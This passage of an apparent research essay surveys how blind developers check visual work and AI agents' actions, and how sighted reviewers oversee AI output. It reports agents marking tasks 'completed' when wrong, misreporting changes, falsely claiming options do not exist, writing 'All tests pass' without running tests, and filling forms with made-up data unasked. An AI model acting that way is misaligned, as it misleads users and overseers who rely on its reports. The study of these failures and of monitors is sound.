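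Ten blind or visually impaired developers each worked with a sighted researcher to edit and reorganise the code of a word-guessing game, with and without CodeWalk. With CodeWalk, the pairs needed to talk less about where they were in the code, which left more time to discuss the code itself. The sighted researcher led every session and knew which version was in use, so expectations could have affected the results. The study measured how well the pairs coordinated rather than how many bugs they caught.

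### Reading a page's code without seeing the page

A blind web developer can read every line of a page's code and still not know what the page looks like. Norman, Arber and Kuber, in *How Accessible is the Process of Web Interface Design?*, interviewed six blind web developers in 2013. All six preferred to write code in a plain text editor. They listened to the page in a browser and switched between editor and browser until they had fixed the errors. Listening reveals a missing link or a table in the wrong order, but not a heading that is too close to a picture.

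They relied mainly on sighted people to get the appearance right. Two kept a file of sighted designers' formatting rules, and another used ready-made templates. One remembered the codes for colours from when he could still see them. Some also asked sighted colleagues to check the result, though most skipped this check when a site was for blind visitors.

Developers who check a finished page by listening to it can miss visual faults. One developer told Pandey that she could hear two separate buttons when a sighted person could see only one, because one was on top of the other. To avoid this, some developers calculated the position of every element in pixels, but that took a lot of mental effort, and a sighted person still had to spot-check the result.

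Layout managers remove much of the arithmetic because the developer specifies how the elements relate to each other, such as a button below a text box, and the software works out the positions. Pandey, Bondre and colleagues, in *Accessibility of UI Frameworks and Libraries for Programmers with Visual Impairments*, analysed 96 mailing-list discussions and interviewed 18 programmers. One said that a layout tool gave him "a reasonable degree of confidence" that the controls were where he had put them. He hadn't found anything as convenient for websites.

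Other aids let developers inspect a layout directly. Pandey and colleagues list tactile printouts of web pages, beads that users arrange on a sensing board, and an NVDA add-on that speaks the size and position of each element. A phone can also help, because its screen reader speaks whatever is under the user's finger. But developers can't use any of these aids to judge whether the page looks good.

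A team that has only sighted people check its interface can miss faults that a blind colleague would notice immediately. For example, sighted developers can drag the parts of a form into place in any order and it will look the same, but a screen-reader user may then hear the "Send" button before the box for the message. One blind engineer had to tell his sighted colleagues to watch for this.

### White text on a white header

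For *DesignChecker*, Huh and Pavel (2024) interviewed nine blind and low-vision web developers, eight of whom asked sighted people to review their designs. The feedback was often vague, such as "This doesn't look good now", and reviewers could be too polite to be useful. One developer said he couldn't judge a reviewer's taste, so he couldn't tell good advice from bad. Sighted colleagues can therefore check whether a button is visible much more reliably than whether a colour scheme works.

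Huh and Pavel also had two researchers review 20 websites made by blind and low-vision developers. The researchers found, on average, about four text legibility problems and four alignment problems per site. They didn't review sites by sighted developers, so we don't know how many of these problems are common among people without design training.

They then built DesignChecker, a browser extension that finds such problems and suggests changes to the code. Eight blind and low-vision developers spent up to 20 minutes improving one page with it and up to 20 minutes on another with their usual tools. They fixed an average of 2.8 problems with their usual tools and 6.4 with DesignChecker, based on the individual results (the paper gives the DesignChecker average as 6.6). Seven of the eight fixed more with DesignChecker.

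Three people stopped early when using their usual tools. One of them said, "I know something's wrong but I don't know what they are." Another participant changed a header's background to white to match the article below it, which made the header's white text invisible. The code might have looked like this:

```
header { background-color: white; }
header h1 { color: white; }
```

A screen reader would speak the heading as usual. Someone who read these two lines together would spot the mistake, but in a real file they could be hundreds of lines apart.

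The programmer in Chen and colleagues' study combined reading the code, having Copilot check screenshots and asking a sighted colleague for a final look. That would give him three chances to catch the white heading. Reading the code might be enough. If not, Copilot might notice that the heading is missing from the screenshot, especially if he asks for it by its wording. But Copilot might also report the heading as visible because it is in the code. The colleague would see an empty white strip. It makes sense for the colleague to look last, because fewer faults should remain by then and the colleague needs to look only once.

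DesignChecker handles the white heading more reliably, because it calculates the contrast from the two colours. It also reads text sizes and margins from the code, and checks for elements whose edges are slightly out of line. The code doesn't show where a line of text will break, so DesignChecker runs text recognition on a screenshot. It uses GPT-4 for questions of taste, such as whether a font is easy to read or which colours go together. GPT-4's suggestions appear in the same report as the measurements, but a user who accepts them is relying on a model's judgement.

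Following the rules can also make a page worse. When Huh and Pavel tried the tool on copies of five real sites, extra space around one login box split "Lost Password" across two lines. Another page came out better aligned but less balanced than the original.

Participants' average confidence in their designs rose from 2.5 out of 7 with their usual tools to 5.4 with DesignChecker. Some of the increase was probably justified, since they had fixed more problems. But Huh and Pavel didn't ask visitors what they thought of the pages, and one participant said a better score from the tool would be enough to make them "so confident".

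### Describing a 3D model well enough to change it

A web page's developer can read its code, but many people who make things with 3D printers start from a downloaded model, which is usually just a long list of the points and triangles that make up its surface. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) asked whether spoken descriptions could give blind makers enough information to change such a model.

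Gene Kim, a blind engineer, first had 12 sighted people describe 3D models to him while he copied them in clay. They all began with an overview, then divided the model into named parts. They used geometric terms, comparisons such as "looks like an ice cream cone", and references to the body. The researchers turned these descriptions into scripts. Sighted researchers then played an AI, reading the scripts to 10 blind and low-vision people, who could ask questions. Each participant made a clay copy and requested a change to the model. The researchers had checked the scripts for accuracy, so the study tested what descriptions can do when the AI doesn't make anything up.

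Even these descriptions often weren't enough. Participants found them too long to take in, but nearly all wanted more detail. Six of the ten had trouble deciding on a change because they didn't know whether the model already had the feature they were thinking of. One wanted to add claws to a dragon without knowing whether it had any. Kim and colleagues call this the "use-to-editing gap". A description can give someone a good general idea of an object without the details they need to change it.

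They distinguish four ways a description can fail. For a dragon with claws, these might be:

- **Accuracy:** the description gives the wrong number of claws.
- **Completeness:** it doesn't mention the claws.
- **Expression:** it places a claw "on the left", meaning the dragon's left, and the listener imagines the other side.
- **Navigation:** the system has information about the claws, but the listener never asks for it.

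A sighted person comparing the description with the model would catch the wrong number. They could easily miss the problem with "left", because they can see which side it means. They would find nothing wrong in the navigation case, since the information is there. Finding the last two problems requires watching a blind person use the description for a real task.

Some participants tested their understanding by describing a part in their own words and asking whether they had it right, which is a good way to catch a misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues also suggest having systems describe the same part in several ways, so that a contradiction reveals a mistake. As with photographs, agreement between the descriptions is weaker evidence that they are correct.

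Two participants rated their understanding 7 out of 7 for both of their models, but their clay copies got the lowest scores in the study. This looks like serious overconfidence, but the scores also depend on skill with clay, and only one researcher assigned them. Kim and colleagues didn't intend the confidence ratings as evidence. Only two of the ten participants had made 3D models before, so experienced makers might ask better questions.

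### Code, description and shape together

Some blind makers avoid the problem by writing models as code. In OpenSCAD, a program for doing this, a small plate with a screw hole could look like this:

```
difference() {
    cube([40, 20, 5]);
    translate([10, 10, -1]) cylinder(h = 5, d = 4);
}
```

The "difference" command cuts the cylinder out of the plate, which is 5 mm thick. The cylinder starts 1 mm below the plate and is 5 mm high, so it stops 4 mm into the plate and leaves 1 mm of plastic across the top of the hole. An AI that saw the plate only from below could describe it as having a round hole, and a listener would assume that a screw could go through. The code shows that it can't. Changing the cylinder's height to 7 mm would make the hole go all the way through.

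A11yShape, which Kim and colleagues discuss, links OpenSCAD code to a list of the 3D model's parts and an AI-written description of them. A blind programmer who reads in the description that a part has a hole can go to the line of code that makes it and check its depth. The code is a better check than a second description because it defines the model's shape. ShapeCAD, which they also discuss, presents OpenSCAD models on a surface of moving pins that the maker can feel, but the surface's resolution is too low for fine detail.

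These systems are less useful for a downloaded model that has no readable code. Software can still measure its width or count its triangles, and the maker can print it and feel the result. Printing also lets the maker check things that can't be confirmed from code, such as whether the screw fits.

### What a measurement can settle

A blind reviewer can check many visual properties without asking anyone, provided the software exposes the right information:

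| Property | Check without a viewer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in a diagram | Read the text that generated it | Labels that overlap in the drawing |
| Text size and margins | Read the values from the code | Whether they suit the page |
| Contrast | Calculate it from the two colours | Text that crosses a photograph |
| Overlap and alignment | Compare positions on the finished page | Whether an overlap is deliberate |
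| Line breaks | Run text recognition on a screenshot | Words the software misreads |
| Size of a 3D part | Read the code or measure the file | Whether the printed part fits |

Someone who can see the page still has to judge its balance, its clutter and whether it looks professional. DesignChecker partly replaces this judgement by comparing the page with 100 other websites, which shows what is common but not necessarily what is good. Its sources can also disagree, as when its guidelines recommended body text of 16 to 20 pixels but one participant's favourite site used larger text.

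Viewers disagree about taste too, so a blind designer may want more than one opinion on a colour scheme. For most other questions, one colleague is probably enough, especially if the designer has already checked the measurements and can ask something specific, such as which button the colleague notices first. That is easier to answer honestly than whether the design looks good.

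## AI agents that act on websites and desktops for blind users

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a website or desktop program by clicking and typing. The user asks for something in a sentence, such as the cheapest sparkling water in a shop, and the agent uses the menus and buttons to find it.

An AI agent can carry out a user's request on a website by repeating a short cycle. TaxyAI, an open-source agent for web browsers, starts from the page's code, removes anything invisible and numbers each remaining button, link and text box. A language model receives this shortened page, the user's request and a list of the agent's actions so far, then picks the next action, such as typing "sparkling water" into the search box. TaxyAI carries out the action, reads the changed page and starts again. Agents for desktop programs can work from the description that Windows gives to screen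 readers, usually together with a screenshot, so a button with no name in that description can cause trouble for the agent as well as for a blind user.

A coding agent leaves changed files that someone can review, but a shopping agent may leave only one item in a cart. Whether it is the right item depends partly on the other items the agent passed over. The user therefore has to oversee the agent's actions and choices, many of which aren't recorded in the result.

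Sighted users can watch what an agent clicks and take over when they want to. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks. The sighted people mostly used a mouse, and the others mostly used a keyboard. An agent that also used the keyboard might be easier for a screen-reader user to follow, but it would currently perform worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of the tasks when it worked as usual and 41.7% when it could use only the keyboard.

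### Three drinks at the same price

For *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a modified version of TaxyAI for a week. They made 638 requests, of which 576 were tasks that the websites allowed. TaxyAI reported completing 484 of these:

| What happened in the 484 "completed" tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | 189 |
| The agent made a plain mistake | 113 |
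| The request left out something important, such as a travel date | 107 |
| Several options fitted the request and the agent picked one | 75 |

By this count, "completed" was true only 39% of the time. The count is a little strict, because someone who asks for the cheapest drink and gets one of the cheapest has got what they asked for. Counting all 75 tasks in the last row as successes raises the figure only to 55%.

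In the study, an agent asked to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to the cart chose one of three flavours that cost the same but had different ratings, and didn't mention the other two. A sighted person watching the screen could have seen all three side by side, but a screen-reader user had no reason to go back to the page, where they could have found the others.

Interviews afterwards showed that participants had been unaware of the other options in 95% of such cases. Peng and colleagues don't report the number of cases, and with four participants the percentage is only a rough guide. One participant said that without the interview, "I wouldn't even know there were multiple choices available at the same price."

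The participants still liked the agent. On a set of their own tasks, they succeeded 40% of the time with it and 25% with a screen reader alone, and took about 42 seconds per task instead of 217. Checking the agent's work by redoing the task with a screen reader would therefore take somewhat more time than the agent had saved.

### Deciding when to pause

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that tries to stop when the user has a choice to make. Before each action, it follows a rule like this:

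```
important actions still to do          -> do them
a choice, and enough details to offer  -> pause and ask
a choice, but too few details          -> find out more
no choice                              -> carry on
```

For the sparkling water, the important actions are searching and sorting by price. Morae does both before pausing, because until then it has nothing useful to offer. It then checks, among other things, whether several drinks share the lowest price. If they do, and it knows their flavours and ratings, it plays a tone and presents the options as a form that the screen reader can read. It plays other sounds when it clicks, types or finishes an action.

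Morae answers each of its own questions with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important", and only "yes" counts as a choice. When the answer is "unanswerable", it therefore carries on as if there were no choice, which is risky for someone who can't see the page.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae and Operator, an agent from OpenAI, on 128 tasks that needed a pause and 128 that didn't. They ran each task three times and reported average percentages, which work out at roughly these numbers of tasks:

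| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause needed:** paused at the right step | 84 | 65 |
| Paused too early | 8 | 18 |
| Paused too late or not at all | 36 | 45 |
| **No pause needed:** finished correctly | 57 | 71 |
| Paused anyway | 49 | 28 |
| Failed without pausing | 22 | 29 |

Morae caught more of the choices but also asked more unnecessary questions, and the two agents' overall success rates were almost the same (55.2% and 53.1%). Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on the stakes. An unnecessary question about drinks takes a few seconds to answer, but failing to ask about a travel date could cost the user the price of a flight. Peng and colleagues suggest that a future version should pause more readily at a payment than while scrolling. One blind user who tried Morae wanted people to be able to choose how readily it pauses, since she was comfortable letting the agent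 proceed but others might not be.

### Ten people and three agents

In the final part of the study, ten blind or low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI on nine tasks in a shop, a calendar and a document editor. One task was to buy the highest-rated beer.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched their preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
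| Time | 129 s | 87 s | 56 s |
| Awareness of results, out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest. Its pauses probably explain much of the improvement in choices, but Operator also worked in a remote browser and sent back pictures of the page, so participants couldn't inspect the result with their own screen readers. A version of Operator that ran on the user's computer might have scored better without pausing any more often.

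The awareness scores are participants' own ratings, and people can feel well informed about a result that is wrong. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, Operator reported that it had changed a slide's background to purple, but it had actually changed the background to light blue.

### Twelve desktop programs

All three of those agents are now old. A more recent assessment, *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), covers desktop programs. Eight blind screen-reader users installed an agent called OLLA on their own computers and used it for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word, Excel, Zoom and Spotify. OLLA ran on GPT-5 during the study, and Kodandaram and colleagues later repeated the commands with four other models. Four people judged the results:

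| Model | Succeeded | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude could be due to chance. Newer models would probably do better than any of these, but it is still useful to know how these failed. The agents did well when a command matched a button they could find immediately, such as one for changing a font. They did worse when the right control was inside another menu or the command had several parts.

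Partly completed tasks are the hardest for a listener, because something has changed and it may sound like success. When GPT-5 partly completed a task, it did an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before going wrong. In about a fifth of these cases, it had dropped one of the user's requirements. The last column below suggests how a screen-reader user could discover some typical failures:

| Command | What the agent did | Possible check |
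|---|---|---|
| Save this file as a PDF | Chose PDF but never pressed Save | Look for the file |
| Change the font to Arial and the size to 14 | Changed only the font | Have the screen reader report the formatting |
| Insert a footer with the page number centred | Put the number on the right | Check the alignment |
| Create a new sheet | Kept creating more sheets | Count the sheets |
| Set custom margins | Reported that Word had no such option | Search the menus |

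The last failure may be the most convincing. Blind people often use programs whose options really are missing or unreachable, so an agent's claim that Word can't do something is believable. The document also hasn't changed, so there is nothing to inspect.

### Whether users noticed the failures

OLLA gave audio feedback after every action and again when it marked the task as finished. This feedback helps a user follow the agent's actions, but it can't reveal a missing one, so someone who hears that the agent has chosen PDF and finished may reasonably assume there is now a PDF.

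Kodandaram and colleagues didn't measure how often participants noticed that a task had failed. The published success rates come from the four judges, and the paper doesn't compare them with the short survey participants could fill in after each task. Participants did notice some failures. For example, some stopped asking for similar edits in OneNote after they had trouble with advanced formatting in Word. Others never gave the agent banking tasks or passwords, so the success rates don't cover the tasks where an unnoticed failure would matter most.

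In interviews, participants asked for more control. One wanted the agent "to ask me before clicking something important". Another said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me," and several wanted help understanding a menu or getting unstuck. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes AskEase, an assistant that offers screen-reader users this kind of guidance. One user combined its suggestions with their own judgment. This is slower than handing over the task, but users who carry out the steps themselves know which actions they took.

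### Every step, only the choices, or a log afterwards

A user who does hand over the task can approve every step, let the agent pause only at real choices, or read a log when it has finished. Here is how each would work for the sparkling water:

| | What the user must hear | What they can miss | If the agent wrongly sees no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Each proposed action | An important request among routine ones | They hear the chosen flavour in time to object, but not that there are others |
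| Pause at choices | The options and how they differ | Mistakes between pauses | They hear nothing, and the agent picks a flavour |
| Read a log | The record of actions, or a summary | Steps that the log leaves out or gets wrong | They learn the flavour afterwards, but probably not the alternatives |

Even approving every step, which seems the safest option, would tell users what the agent was about to do but not what else it could have done. A request to add lime sparkling water to the cart sounds sensible, so the user would probably approve it. Step-by-step approval may be bearable for short tasks, and the tasks that TaxyAI reported completing took an average of 4.5 steps. Longer tasks would repeat, many times over, the trouble that programmers have with permission dialogs in coding agents.

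A compromise is to require approval only for certain actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions, and lists money transfers, deletions and messages to other people among the actions that need a clear policy. In Peng and colleagues' study, TaxyAI had similar instructions to ask before submitting a purchase, but it could add items to a cart without asking. Such a rule works even when the agent doesn't notice that the user might want a different flavour, because it applies to every purchase, but it protects the user's money better than their preferences.

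Pausing only at choices requires the least listening, but it relies entirely on the agent's judgement. In *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026) watched a computer engineer with low vision use Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, by voice. Comet filled in a form with made-up data without asking him, and on another site it chose a product option without telling him about it. It also made no sound while it worked. He could tell it was still busy from a coloured animation around the page, which he could barely see and a totally blind user would have missed. This was one person in one session, so it shows that these problems happen but not how often. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that agents can also lose sighted people's trust by acting on personal preferences, such as the view from a hotel room, without checking them first.

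### What a log contains

A log lets the user hear everything at a convenient time, but people can read one and still miss mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web agent that showed a list of its steps and screenshots. In one task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth price. It estimated the price for six participants, and only three of them noticed.

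These participants could look at the screenshots. Someone working by ear would depend more on the log's text, so a false entry could be harder to catch. The cart is a better place than the log to check what it contains. It is usually text, so a screen-reader user who went there would hear two items.

Changing what the log emphasised seemed to help a little. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though some of the difference may come from the designs being tested on different tasks. A list of assumptions would suit speech, because "assumes you don't live in Washington State" takes a few seconds to hear and the user then knows what to correct. But when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built this list into a full interface, accuracy barely changed (77%, compared with 73%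 for the original). People who wrongly accepted an answer were also more confident about it with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

An agent's closing summary is its own account of what it did, and it can differ from a log that software records with each click. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared recorded actions with closing reports in thousands of real sessions with coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, and the closing report mentioned about one in eleven. Some reports also contained claims with no action behind them, such as "All tests pass" when the agent had never run the tests. A blind user has a strong reason to choose the summary, because hearing 59 actions takes much longer than hearing four claims. A good compromise might be to hear the summary first and then jump from each claim to the recorded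 action behind it, checking any claim that has none.

### Finding the choices an agent overlooked

A second AI model could read the log and look for choices the user should have heard about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this, using software tasks. One part of the test used real sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did, and gave the models only what came before the objection. In one example, the agent's cleanup would have deleted data the user wanted to keep. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even with a tool that organised the evidence. Such a monitor could catch some choices that a pausing agent misses, but a user who heard no warning still couldn't assume there had been no choice to make.

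The monitor also needs a record of the options the agent had. If the log contains only "clicked the first result", no model could discover the other two drinks from it. The agent would have to save the page as it was when it made the choice. In a simple case like this one, ordinary software could then count the drinks at the lowest price and announce "three drinks cost the same", whether or not the agent expected the user to care.

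## How sighted reviewers check AI output, and what the rules expect

Sighted reviewers miss many of the mistakes in AI systems' work even when they can see the full screen, and they often feel sure they have checked it properly.

### Bugs that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew some Python each used a coding agent on six short tasks. On two tasks, the agent's code contained a bug but passed the tests that participants had to run before finishing. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

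One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions might not have revealed this, but testing a $20 charge with a $20 refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden bugs, or 39%:

| What participants did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
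| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the bug but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the bug but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the bug | 28 |

Most people who missed a bug had done some extra checking. Some asked the agent to "check" its code without naming anything to look for. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

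Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. They also spent more of their time not typing when they caught the bug, so someone judging reviewers by their activity could easily mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the bugs and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Results also varied widely by bug, with participants fixing one 75% of the time and another only 8%. A different set of bugs could have given a very different average, so 39% isn't a general detection rate for sighted reviewers. It also can't be meaningfully compared with the 42% of dictation errors that blind listeners identified in short messages,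 because the tasks are too different.

### Judging a one-line check

A reviewer with too much code to read could instead read a short statement of what the code must do. In Python, this can be an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. Kaufman and Murali tested whether people can tell good assertions from bad ones in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). They showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, and every function came with an AI-written assertion about what it returned.

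One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, listing each number once. A faulty assertion required the duplicates from the first list to be kept. If that list contained 1 twice, the assertion accepted only "1, 1" and rejected the correct answer, "1".

Programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases.

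AI-written explanations didn't help overall. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Newer models probably write fewer bad assertions, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the ones that remain.

Reviewers who look at code for longer don't necessarily find more faults. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which the researchers had labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. The code contained planted faults,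 but the researchers didn't measure how many of these the participants found.

### Approving what an agent does

A reviewer may also have to approve an agent's actions, such as running commands, whose effects may never appear in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and have more prompts to answer.

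According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic ran a better test, which measured whether people notice a dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. During each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

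Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic classifier that allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 (89%). Human reviewers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify changing the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this comparison. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were low from the start.

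People may also overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read these requests carefully. One participant said there was "no way" to go through them all.

Even careful reading may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command rather than what it will do to the user's files. A request to run this looks routine:

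```
python3 setup.py
```

Approving the command runs whatever code is in setup.py. Reviewers can't tell what that code will do from the command alone, whether they read it on screen or hear it through a screen reader.

Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. On those plans, the blind programmer in the download example would hear the permission prompt only after choosing manual approval, or when the classifier had blocked the agent too often. The programmer has much less to listen to, but an indirect check replaces their own review.

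### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

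The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Other experiments report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. The experts also changed 29 incorrect answers to correct ones. Time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent.

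A common remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In a study of 457 clinicians described in *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment on a simpler task, in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work.

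Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 199 people in which this reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and made the system less pleasant to use. *AI Watchdog* reports that three such measures failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Reviewers who must explain every approval may also learn to type something meaningless.

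Training might reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of responses from the general public showed it, compared with 3.9% from cadets at West Point, the US military academy. But people who get into West Point differ from the public in many ways besides their training. The cadets also seemed no more willing than the public to follow correct advice, which matters because wrongly rejecting good work is also a mistake.

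Feedback is probably more promising. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of the hidden bugs in the first half of the experiment. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second half. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but participants made extra checks about as often as before, and the checks were better targeted.

The effect of seeing one obvious failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a single success could make a reviewer relax again.

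### When there is too much to read

A large screen doesn't help much when a change is too long to fit on it. A window that shows 50 lines of code holds an eighth of a 400-line change, so a sighted reviewer has to scroll and remember what came before, as a braille reader does with a smaller display. If several agents produce changes this long all day, the reviewer also has to decide which ones to read.

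Many developers don't read all the AI-written code they run. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% of the 116 people surveyed said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 99.1% had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

Reviewers may also become less strict as they see more of an agent's work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents in 2025. The share of reviews that approved a request rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines became 22% less frequent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

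Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload are the most likely explanation. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents probably improved during 2025, and better code would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Without a count of the bugs reviewers missed, we can't tell how much of the shift was a mistake.

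Some changes get no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate was about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with AI use, and below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once.

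Having another AI do the review doesn't seem to solve the problem. A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. But teams with more to review may be more likely to try AI review, which could hide a benefit.

Unfamiliar code makes review even harder. One developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit", but he didn't know what a mistake in Go would look like.

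### A proof of 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof he published on 20 November 2026 is 17 million lines long. At the reading speed estimated earlier for a 400-line change, one person would need about three and a half years of full-time work to read it once without stopping to think.

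Nobody had to, because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully checked.
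- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they were the same.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

A checker might itself contain a bug, but two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers also ran on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere with them.

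Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean users accept without proof. The check matters because a proof could otherwise pass by assuming what it was supposed to show. Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, so an AI helped check an AI's work, but the results came from the checking programs, which other people could also run.

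Agreement between these checkers is much stronger evidence than agreement between image models. Each checker applies exact rules to every step, whereas two image models can both be guessing because of the same glare on a pill bottle.

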